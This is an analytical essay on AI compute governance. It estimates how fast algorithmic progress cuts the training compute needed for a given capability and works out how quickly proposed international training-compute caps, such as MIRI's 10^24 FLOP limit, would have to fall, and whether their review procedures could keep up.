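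Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted one statistical model to the results of many computer vision systems, so they did not have to choose a target. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared how well the models predict text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their starting point was a scaling law:

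L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To let the algorithms improve, Ho and colleagues assumed that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

N_eff = N × e^(a×t) and D_eff = D × e^(b×t)

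Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The fit can estimate the effect of scale from models of different sizes from the same year, and the effect of better algorithms from models of the same size from different years. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows each year by a factor of g = e^(a+b), the efficiency rate.

They tried around 90 versions of this model and tested how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.4). Pooling the ten best versions gives 2.9-fold a year but widens the interval to between 1.6-fold and 256-fold. Most people round both results to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study.

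There are good reasons to distrust the threefold figure. Models grew larger nearly every year, so the data contain few small recent models or large old ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms. The study also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a potentially "devastating rebuttal" and lists a wider interval for the study, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, based on updated data. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the later refinement that has since produced reasoning models.

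### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Later work has produced many more figures for "algorithmic progress" or "efficiency". They describe three different things:

- the catch-up rate, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls;
- the frontier rate, which is how much better methods add each year to the effective compute of the most advanced models;
- the price decline, which is how fast it gets cheaper to use a model of a given ability.

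The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that are close to each other: the threefold figure for pre-training, Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and a threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last estimate comes from the price of running models and has no direct connection to training.

The most widely quoted recent figure is also for price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) has fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM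 inference price trends* found declines between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

This evidence doesn't justify lowering a training cap 13-fold a year, because prices can fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts profit margins, and neither reduces the FLOP needed for training. Training compute can even rise while prices fall. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which takes more compute but makes a model that is cheap to run.

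*The Price of Progress* tries to remove these other influences. It finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold after limiting the data to open models, where profit margins matter less, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the newest attempt to combine the evidence, relies mainly on a similar estimate. In that estimate, the compute needed to run a model with a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli pools this with three estimates for training and gets 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gives the most weight to the compute needed to run models because he mainly wants to know how many AI researchers a company could run on a fixed stock of chips. His pooled rate would therefore suit a limit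 on the speed at which models run, like the one Aguirre proposes, better than a cap on training.

### How fast smaller models catch up

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, measured catch-up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He scored models released between 2023 and 2025 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks. For each of 13 score levels, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through these models to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

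The median fall across the levels is 16-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves about every three months. The average weighted toward levels with more record-setting models is 57-fold a year, or a halving about every two months. This average is the source of the 60 in the title.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better. A tenfold reduction in compute over that time is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year.

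The results for individual capability levels range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. The highest figure starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to outside estimates. The difference appears as progress in the fitted line, but it arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, not because of discoveries made that week.

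One reader objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which many people regard as inefficient. Scher removed them and got a median of 16-fold again and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the reader withdrew that objection. Another problem is that developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and some test questions leak into the training data. Reasoning models can also score higher without more training compute because they do more of their work while answering. The reader still thought threefold was too low for catch-up. Scher's best guess, after weighing other studies, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall at one score level and the reader predicted about 13-fold.

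Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps explain why some figures are so much higher than others. It analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in the data. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, which makes the reduction roughly 3.5-fold a year.

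The records fell faster than this average. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or about sixfold a year. Including small developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or around 60-fold a year, which is close to Scher's weighted average. The gap between 3.5-fold and 60-fold a year arises because the record belongs to whichever developer combines the industry's shared methods with the best private ones, and perhaps some luck. Even within a single company, Mertens and colleagues find that the most efficient tenth of models are at least 41 times as compute-efficient as the least efficient tenth.

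### Epoch AI's capability index

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model that does well on a hard test gets a high capability score even if nobody has run it on the easy ones. They then assume that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

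C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of

g = e^(Δb/k)

They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in size, so that b is constant within each family. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models that were not distilled from others, b rises by 0.297 a year, which gives g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Among the models with the best algorithms for their date, whatever their capability, g is about 9. A more direct calculation, similar to Scher's, gives 10, with results ranging from 2 to 400.

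The result depends heavily on k, which can be estimated from only three model families, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 models suggest that extra compute helps a lot (k = 0.20), which leaves less improvement for algorithms to explain and implies that the compute needed falls fourfold a year. The Llama 3.1 models suggest that extra compute helps less (k = 0.12), which implies a 20-fold fall. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from no progress to 50-fold a year. Sixfold a year is a reasonable central estimate, but I think it is too uncertain to base a treaty on.

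Progress may also have sped up. After April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared, the index rose about twice as fast as it had until then. The index reflects everything that makes models better, including compute, so this doesn't show that algorithmic progress became twice as fast.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this one is meant to include refinement after pre-training. Ho says his guess could easily shift from day to day. One of his examples suggests a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, its 2020 model, but does much better on a broad knowledge test.

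### Which rate a cap should follow

A cap should follow the catch-up rate. To hold capability steady, a regulator has to know the minimum compute now needed to match what the starting limit originally allowed. Catch-up studies measure this for past models.

The frontier rate instead measures how much of the improvement in ever larger models comes from better methods. The two rates would be equal if each new method saved the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. But if some methods save more on larger runs, the frontier rate applies to companies that are free to keep scaling up, which they couldn't do under a cap.

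The developer that matters for a cap is also the most efficient one, so an industry average such as 3.5-fold is too slow a rate to use. Erben and colleagues want the EU threshold to pick out only the most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms make this harder every year. Their approach works for reporting duties, but a cap that moved with the most advanced models would rise as those models grew, which would defeat its purpose.

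### Why the rate may differ at 10^24 FLOP

The best evidence that savings depend on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions helped only a little. All of them together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their individual savings. Including published estimates for things the team didn't test, such as better data, the total is still below 100, compared with the factor of about 22,000 implied by a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

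Most of the missing progress appears to come from two changes that save more compute as training runs grow. One was the move to the transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models before 2017. Epoch AI reports that, in the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. If the trend continues up to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling for another 3.7.

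Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, in total, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, for a developer whose training runs grew with the rest of the field. For a developer whose runs stayed at 10^16 FLOP, it would have fallen by a factor of only about 20, or 1.3-fold a year.

This matters for a cap because some of the measured progress would continue without any new invention. If developers kept training the same kind of transformer but made it larger every year, each new model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of its own size. The study puts this apparent gain at about 63% a year, even though the methods would not have changed. A cap that stops training runs from growing would also stop this part of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case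 in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. In that case, capability would stagnate soon after compute stopped growing, and a cap would hardly need to fall.

Supporters of a fixed cap have several reasons to find this less reassuring. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit of 10^24, so applying the results to a cap requires a very long extrapolation. The experiments also leave out reasoning training and everything else invented after 2023, and they don't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain a large part of recent progress. He notes that models kept improving over the past year although training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if gains require ever larger runs.

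A cap would also change what researchers work on. At present, the companies with the most compute look for methods that work well on their largest runs. If nobody could exceed 10^24 FLOP, their researchers would look for methods that work well at that size, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found was from about 10^23 to 10^21.4 FLOP, so progress well below 10^24 has recently been fast.

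A method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold at 10^25 FLOP may cut it only fivefold at 10^23. Existing methods would therefore save less compute as the cap comes down, and a regulator who kept applying a rate measured on the largest runs would lower the cap further than needed. People who most fear superintelligence would prefer that to lowering it too little, but it would shut down harmless work.

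### Models that learn from stronger models

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate an existing one, makes catch-up look faster than the underlying progress in training methods. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with only 3% of the training compute. That would be a thirtyfold gain if it counted as algorithmic progress, but DistilBERT couldn't have been made without BERT, and training both took slightly more compute than training BERT alone.

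Scher includes distilled models because developers will use existing models to train new ones unless someone stops them. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes them from its main estimate as far as possible, though companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. The right choice for a cap, including distilled models or excluding them, depends on two of the cap's rules.

Aguirre and Dalrymple propose adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Under that rule, most of the apparent saving from distillation disappears, so the rate without distillation applies. MIRI's draft counts only the student's own training, so a developer could distill existing models to get well past the capability that 10^24 FLOP would otherwise allow, and the higher catch-up rates apply.

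Distillation mostly brings a small model closer to its teacher, though, and by itself cannot take it past the best teacher available. Under MIRI's agreement, distillation could remove much of the safety margin between the cap and the frontier, but going beyond the frontier would still take better methods or data. If a cap is set above the largest existing models, there is no stronger teacher to learn from, so catch-up rates that include distillation overstate how fast the cap has to fall.

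### A low, a middle and a high rate

The table converts the main estimates to a factor per year. The ranges aren't directly comparable, since some are 80% intervals, some are 95% intervals and some only show how much the result changes with the method.

| Source | What falls or improves | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image recognition | 2.5 | 1.8–6 |
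| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute, language models | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training compute, from experiments | 2.1 | 1.3 for very small runs |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared industry progress | 3.5 | Not given per year |
| Mertens and colleagues | Catch-up at a low score | 6 | About 60 with small developers |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute at the frontier | 6 | 1–50 |
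| Scher | Catch-up, including distillation | 16 (median), 57 (weighted) | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly compute for running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Roodman | Price of a given score | 13 | Not a training rate |

For calculations, low, middle and high rates of 3, 10 and 60 cover most of this evidence. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also gives a range of 3 to 60.

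The low rate is the rounded result of the 2024 study. MIRI cites it too, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a threefold rate to estimate how fast effective compute grows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a separate statistical method in 2025 and got the same central value, with an interval from 2 to 40. A rate of 2 is possible, especially if a cap has stopped training runs from growing. But the experiments that suggest it leave out data and reasoning training, which have both probably mattered a lot since 2023.

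The middle rate is Ho's best guess, which covers refinement as well as pre-training and is close to the nine- and tenfold results from the capability index. It is lower than Scher's 20, and a lower rate seems right for a cap whose rules limit distillation. However, it rests on one expert's judgement of poor data.

The high rate is Scher's weighted average. Scher considers it too high for a best guess, and it is slightly above the top of Ho's 80% interval. It is still useful for calculations because a cap has to restrain the most efficient developer, and the records that include small developers have fallen about this fast. None of the datasets on training compute covers the models of 2026, which companies built with much more help from AI, so the older studies' estimates could be too low for the current rate.

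| Rate | Factor per year | Halving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7.6 months | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| Middle | 10 | 3.6 months | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI |
| High | 60 | 2.0 months | Scher, weighted average |

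## How far would each cap have had to fall by now?

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, Miotti and Wasil's cap of November 2023 would have to be about 30 times lower by December 2026 to hold capability at the same level. It would have to be 1,200 times lower if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and 300,000 times lower if it falls sixtyfold. Newer caps would need smaller cuts, but MIRI's, which is thirteen months old, would still have to fall by a factor of between 3 and 84 across the same range of rates.

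### The proposals side by side

The table covers every proposal that gives a FLOP figure for its ban and compares that figure with the largest training run known at the time.

| Proposal | Date | Ban (FLOP) | Duties start at | Largest run then (FLOP) | Ban ÷ largest run | Efficiency rate stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge, limit for companies | 2023 | 10^23 | None described | 2×10^25 | 1/200 | None described |
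| Bilge, limit for everyone | 2023 | 2.5×10^25 | Shared laboratory only, from 10^23 FLOP | 2×10^25 | 1.25 | None described |
| Miotti and Wasil, draft treaty | November 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 FLOP | 2×10^25 | 1/20 | None |
| Aguirre, 2024 version | September 2024 | 10^26 (example) | 10^25 FLOP | 5×10^25 | 2 | 2.5-fold, from image recognition |
| PauseAI | October 2024 | 10^25 | 1 billion parameters (example) | 5×10^25 | 1/5 | None |
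| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Below 10 | 2.5-fold, from image recognition |
| *A Narrow Path* | April 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Below 10 | None in ControlAI's brief |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | 10^25 (example) | None | 5×10^26 | 1/50 | None |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 FLOP | 5×10^26 | 1/500 | 3-fold |

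Two October 2023 papers on MAGIC, the international consortium that would be exempt from the cap, use the same 10^24 FLOP cap as the draft treaty, so they don't have separate rows. The draft treaty cites Bilge's treaty, which came out earlier, but the calculations below treat both as dating from November 2023.

GPT-4 had the largest training run at that point. Kumar and Manning give 5×10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, and only 3.8×10^25 for the largest model of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They don't give exact figures for the two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, so the ratios for the two caps of 10^27 are upper bounds. Both caps are only twice the largest run if we include Grok 4, which xAI released that July.

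The ratio also gives a rough idea of how much of the industry a cap would shut down. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2017 to 2023, models up to a tenth the size of the year's largest run together used about a tenth of all training compute, and models up to a hundredth the size used about a hundredth. On that pattern, Miotti and Wasil's cap would have allowed only models that together used about 5% of training compute, and MIRI's cap only models that together used about 0.2%. The real shares are probably somewhat higher because the data leave out many small models.

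### Why two earlier lists give other figures

Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 survey gives thresholds for four proposals, and all four bans match the ones above. The column headed "Miotti" in their table refers to *A Narrow Path*, which sets its ban at 10^27 FLOP, not the 2023 treaty, which sets its ban a thousand times lower.

They also list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit for Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention the figure only as an example from other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues probably had a ban in mind, because their paper is about preventing training above a threshold and Koopmanschap is one of its co-authors. However, they write that crossing 10^25 FLOP would "trigger higher scrutiny", which sounds like a regulated threshold. The survey omits PauseAI, Bilge and the 2023 treaty, presumably because it covers only proposals with detailed enforcement measures.

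The 2025 review by Scholefield and colleagues differs more from the table above. It lists limits of different kinds: 10^21 FLOP for Miotti and Wasil, where a developer takes on duties under the draft treaty; 10^23 for Bilge, where companies must leave the work to a shared laboratory; 10^24 for Robert Trager and colleagues, above which firms would need a licence to train; and 10^25 for PauseAI, where its ban begins. The licensing threshold is a regulated threshold, so it doesn't belong in the table. Two pages later the review also gives the higher limits, 10^24 FLOP for MAGIC and 2.5×10^25 for Bilge, which agree with the table. The review's web sources date from February 2025, too early for the four newest caps.

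### Bringing the caps up to December 2026

To hold effective compute constant, each cap has to fall from C0 to C0 / g^t. Here, t is the number of years since the cap was published.

For Miotti and Wasil's treaty, t is 37 months, or 3.08 years. At threefold a year, 3^3.08 is about 29.5, and 10^24 / 29.5 is about 3.4×10^22 FLOP. For the cap in Keep the Future Human, t is 21 months, or 1.75 years. Since 3^1.75 is about 6.8, that cap falls from 10^27 to about 1.5×10^26 FLOP. The other entries follow in the same way:

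| Cap | As published (FLOP) | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge, companies | 10^23 | 3.4×10^21 | 8.3×10^19 | 3.3×10^17 |
| Bilge, everyone | 2.5×10^25 | 8.4×10^23 | 2.1×10^22 | 8.2×10^19 |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | 3.4×10^22 | 8.3×10^20 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Aguirre, 2024 | 10^26 | 8.4×10^24 | 5.6×10^23 | 1.0×10^22 |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | 9.3×10^23 | 6.8×10^22 | 1.4×10^21 |
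| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 1.5×10^26 | 1.8×10^25 | 7.7×10^23 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 1.6×10^26 | 2.2×10^25 | 1.1×10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2.5×10^24 | 5.6×10^23 | 6.0×10^22 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 3.0×10^23 | 8.3×10^22 | 1.2×10^22 |

If Aguirre's 2025 cap had been lowered at his own rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would now be about 2×10^26 FLOP. MIRI's cap would be about 4×10^22 FLOP if it had been lowered twentyfold a year, the rate Scher later gave as a best guess.

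Even at the low rate, the highest cap would now be 1.6×10^26 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train Grok 4 and an eighth of the informal estimate for the largest models of 2026. All of these caps would therefore be well below the frontier if they had been kept up to date, so a high starting limit only delays when a cap begins to constrain companies.

A cap of a given size is also looser the later it is proposed. MIRI proposed 10^24 FLOP two years after Miotti and Wasil did, which makes MIRI's cap 9 times looser at the low rate and 100 times looser at the middle rate. PauseAI's cap is ten times higher than MIRI's, but at the low rate it would have had to fall to 9.3×10^23 FLOP by now, just below MIRI's starting cap.

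None of the nine limits is in force, so this table uses each proposal's publication date as the starting date by convention. This suits proposals that define their cap relative to the models of the day, such as PauseAI's, better than it suits MIRI's. MIRI had already allowed for progress during a delay of one to two years, which would put the start at roughly now, so it might object to having its cap lowered at all.

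Some of the updated bans would now be below the threshold where duties were supposed to begin. At the low rate, the ban in Aguirre's 2024 version would be at 8.4×10^24 FLOP, while registration would still start at 10^25. At the middle rate, the ban in Miotti and Wasil's treaty would also be below its regulated threshold. An agreement that lowers its ban therefore has to lower its regulated threshold as well, or there will be no range in which training runs are legal but inspected.

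It's hard to see how anyone could enforce the lowest caps in the table. Aguirre gives the speed of the RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card, as 330 trillion FLOP/s. Running at full speed, one card would reach Miotti and Wasil's updated cap in a little over three years at the low rate, 29 days at the middle rate and under three hours at the high rate. If the middle rate is right, a ban from 2023 would already have to cover home computers. A hidden cluster of 100 H100 chips would reach the low-rate cap in four days. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a cluster of this size fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. They examine enforcement at several facility sizes but leave open how quickly the required size shrinks.

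Small differences between rows mean little, because the proposals count FLOP differently. Miotti and Wasil, for example, use a 32-bit definition. In the first version of his essay, Aguirre wanted to standardise on 16-bit operations, because the speed of AI hardware can vary by a factor of about ten depending on numerical precision and hardware design. A tenfold difference in the count equals about two years of algorithmic progress at the low rate and one year at the middle rate.

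The high rate also overstates how fast the cap in Keep the Future Human would have had to fall. That rate includes gains from distillation, but Keep the Future Human counts the teacher model's compute toward a distilled model's total.

### How long each cap would last if nobody lowered it

Suppose instead that a cap stays where it started. The same formula as for MIRI's cap, t = ln(F/C0) / ln g, gives the number of years until developers can lawfully match the effective compute of the largest run at publication, F:

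| Cap below the frontier | F/C0 | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold | Years at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Miotti and Wasil | 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 50 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Bilge, companies | 200 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Scher and colleagues | 500 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Two of these caps would already have run out, even at the low rate. Developers could have matched the October 2024 frontier under PauseAI's cap by spring 2026, and the November 2023 frontier under Miotti and Wasil's by that summer. (They could have matched GPT-4, PauseAI's own reference point, much sooner, since Gemini Ultra had already overtaken it when PauseAI published.) At the middle rate, Bilge's limit for companies would also have run out in early 2026. MIRI's would last until mid-2031 at the low rate, summer 2028 at the middle rate, or spring 2027 at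 the high rate.

The estimates of F behind these dates could be off by a factor of three either way, which would shift the dates by a year at the low rate, about six months at the middle rate and three months at the high rate. There is also reason to think the dates are too late, because F measures the compute a developer used, and a wasteful run overstates how much is needed to reach the frontier. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models of its time, so a developer under MIRI's cap would have less than a factor of 500 to make up.

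DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough check on the low rate. It used a sixth of GPT-4's compute 21 months later, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Since DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster than that.

The formula gives no waiting time for a cap that starts above the frontier, because developers may match the largest existing run on the first day. For these caps the useful number is how much the permitted effective compute would have grown by December 2026:

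| Cap above the frontier | Growth at 3-fold | Growth at 10-fold | Growth at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge, everyone | 30 times | 1,200 times | 300,000 times |
| Aguirre, 2024 | 12 times | 180 times | 10,000 times |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 6.8 times | 56 times | 1,300 times |
| *A Narrow Path* | 6.2 times | 46 times | 920 times |

Even at the low rate of algorithmic progress, a company under a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP could now lawfully train a model that would have taken 6.8×10^27 FLOP in March 2025. That is about 14 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At the middle rate, the figure would be over 100 times Grok 4's compute.

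### A low start or a falling cap?

Starting ten times lower gains 2.1 years at the low rate, one year at the middle rate and about seven months at the high rate. MIRI's cap is a thousand times lower than the two caps of 10^27 FLOP, so it gains 6.3, 3 or 1.7 years. The gain is the same however much compute a dangerous system would need when the agreement began, as long as that amount is above both caps. If superintelligence took 10^28 FLOP with the methods available at that time (an invented number), then at the low rate a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP would delay it by 2.1 years and a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP by 8.4 years.

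A low starting cap provides a one-time margin that yearly improvements in algorithms use up. Over ten years at the low rate, a cap has to fall by a factor of 59,000 to keep effective compute constant, which is over a hundred times the 500-fold margin MIRI starts with. For a pause of two or three years, a low starting cap can provide nearly all the protection, unless algorithms improve close to sixtyfold a year. For a pause of ten years, most of the protection has to come from lowering the cap or slowing algorithmic research. *A Narrow Path* aims for 20 years and starts above the frontier, so its starting cap provides no protection once developers reach it.

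Lowering a cap too slowly is still worth something. If an agreement divides the cap by d each year, the time becomes

t = ln(F/C0) / (ln g − ln d)

as long as g is larger than d. If the members of MIRI's agreement halved the cap every year, it would last 15 years at the low rate instead of 5.7. At the middle rate the same halving would extend it only from 2.7 years to 3.9. A modest schedule works well against slow progress and poorly against fast progress.

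I think the more important advantage of a low start is that it depends much less on knowing g. Going from the low rate to the high rate changes how long a given margin lasts by a factor of 3.7, but it changes the correct level for Miotti and Wasil's cap after only three years by a factor of 10,000. A government that chooses a low starting limit knows roughly how many years it will last, while one that relies on lowering the cap could easily pick the wrong rate. Suppose it lowers the cap threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold. With MIRI's margin, developers would need about five years to match the old frontier. With a cap set exactly at the frontier, they would be allowed 37 times the old frontier's effective compute after three years.

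All three rates come from a period with no caps on training compute, and a cap might lower or raise them. If Miotti and Wasil's treaty had been in force since 2023, for example, no developer in a member state could lawfully have trained Gemini Ultra, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok 4, and smaller models could not have been trained on their outputs.

The rate matters most for MIRI's proposal, because its agreement would also restrict algorithmic research. If the restrictions cut g to 1.2, a cap of 10^24 FLOP could stay unchanged for 34 years before anyone matched the 2025 frontier. That would gain far more time than choosing a different starting limit from the table, but nobody knows whether a research ban could lower the rate that far.

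## Could the proposed procedures lower a cap fast enough?

Unless a research ban nearly stops algorithmic progress, somebody has to keep lowering the cap. None of the proposals, from Yudkowsky's 2023 article to MIRI's draft agreement, specifies a factor by which to divide the cap each year. They leave reductions to a yearly review, a vote or an agency's discretion, or make no provision for them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a standing body that acts every few months could probably keep up. If it falls tenfold a year, most of these procedures would be too slow even if everyone involved wanted to lower the cap.

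Two ideas come close to a numerical rate. Dalrymple wanted to write a daily schedule into the rules, but that schedule would raise the limit, and it doesn't specify a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold expressed in the effective compute of a fixed year, such as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. The legal figure would stay the same, but the permitted FLOP would fall as algorithms improved, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. The paper discusses this for laws that attach duties to large models, but it would work the same way for a ban. There is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, so an official would still have to choose a test and estimate how fast efficiency improves.

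### Who decides, and who can block

| Proposal | Who lowers the cap | Votes needed | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty | Conference of member states; later an agency | Not specified | At least yearly | Progress in AI, no test named |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | MAGIC, the exempt consortium | MAGIC's own decision | Not specified | Not specified |
| Dalrymple | Neutral board of experts | A vote, majority not specified | After each discovery | A discovery that saves compute |
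| Aguirre, 2025 | International agency, with the signatories | Not specified | Not specified | Better algorithms |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Regulators, advised by an expert panel | Not specified | Regularly | Capability tests |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | No veto from the United States or China | Any time; emergency cuts last 30 days | Tests of models trained under the agreement |

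PauseAI's proposal has no lowering provision, and Scholefield and colleagues describe none in Bilge's treaty.

Most proposals don't specify a voting rule for lowering the cap, so it is unclear whether one government with a large AI industry could block a cut. Scher and colleagues do specify one, and their draft lets either the United States or China block a cut.

A yearly conference of all member states is the slowest of these bodies and has the most people who can object, but it has the advantage of legitimacy because every government that has to enforce the new limit has had a say in it. A standing agency can act between conferences, but it needs staff who understand the latest training methods and can get data from the companies. An expert board with a single task should be faster still, though governments would presumably fight over who sits on it. A two-country executive council can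 enforce its decisions, but its members are the two countries with the most to lose from a lower cap.

Under nearly all of these designs, the cap stays where it is if nobody acts, and under Dalrymple's it rises. A government that prefers a looser cap can therefore keep it from being lowered just by delaying the decision, for example by asking for another study or sending the question to next year's conference.

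MIRI's emergency cut is nominally the fastest procedure, but it lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in only 1.2 days, so waiting for the cut to lapse would delay the run by a month but have little other effect. The emergency cut helps if the two governments are likely to agree but need time.

Fixing an interval for reviews would also help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies, which were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every X years". On that evidence, a clause that allows changes "as needed" will lead to fewer changes than one that sets a deadline.

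### How far a cap drifts between revisions

Suppose the responsible body corrects the cap perfectly every T years. Before each correction, the effective compute that developers may lawfully use grows by a factor of

D = g^T

where g is the efficiency rate. For the low, middle and high rates, this gives:

| Time between corrections | 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
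| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 years | 27 | 1,000 | 216,000 |

Heim and Koessler want regulators to review their thresholds at least every couple of months, and more often if progress speeds up. Scholefield and colleagues cite this as advice to revise thresholds that often, but Heim and Koessler only advise checking whether they need revising. If regulators did correct a cap every two months, the effective compute it allows would grow between corrections by about 20% at the low rate of algorithmic progress, and would double at the high rate. A 20% change is much less than the error in any outside estimate of training compute.

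The last row corresponds to MIRI's review conferences, which would be held every three years. They review the whole agreement, and the technical body can propose a lower cap at any time, but Scher and colleagues accept that the conferences may have to be held more often.

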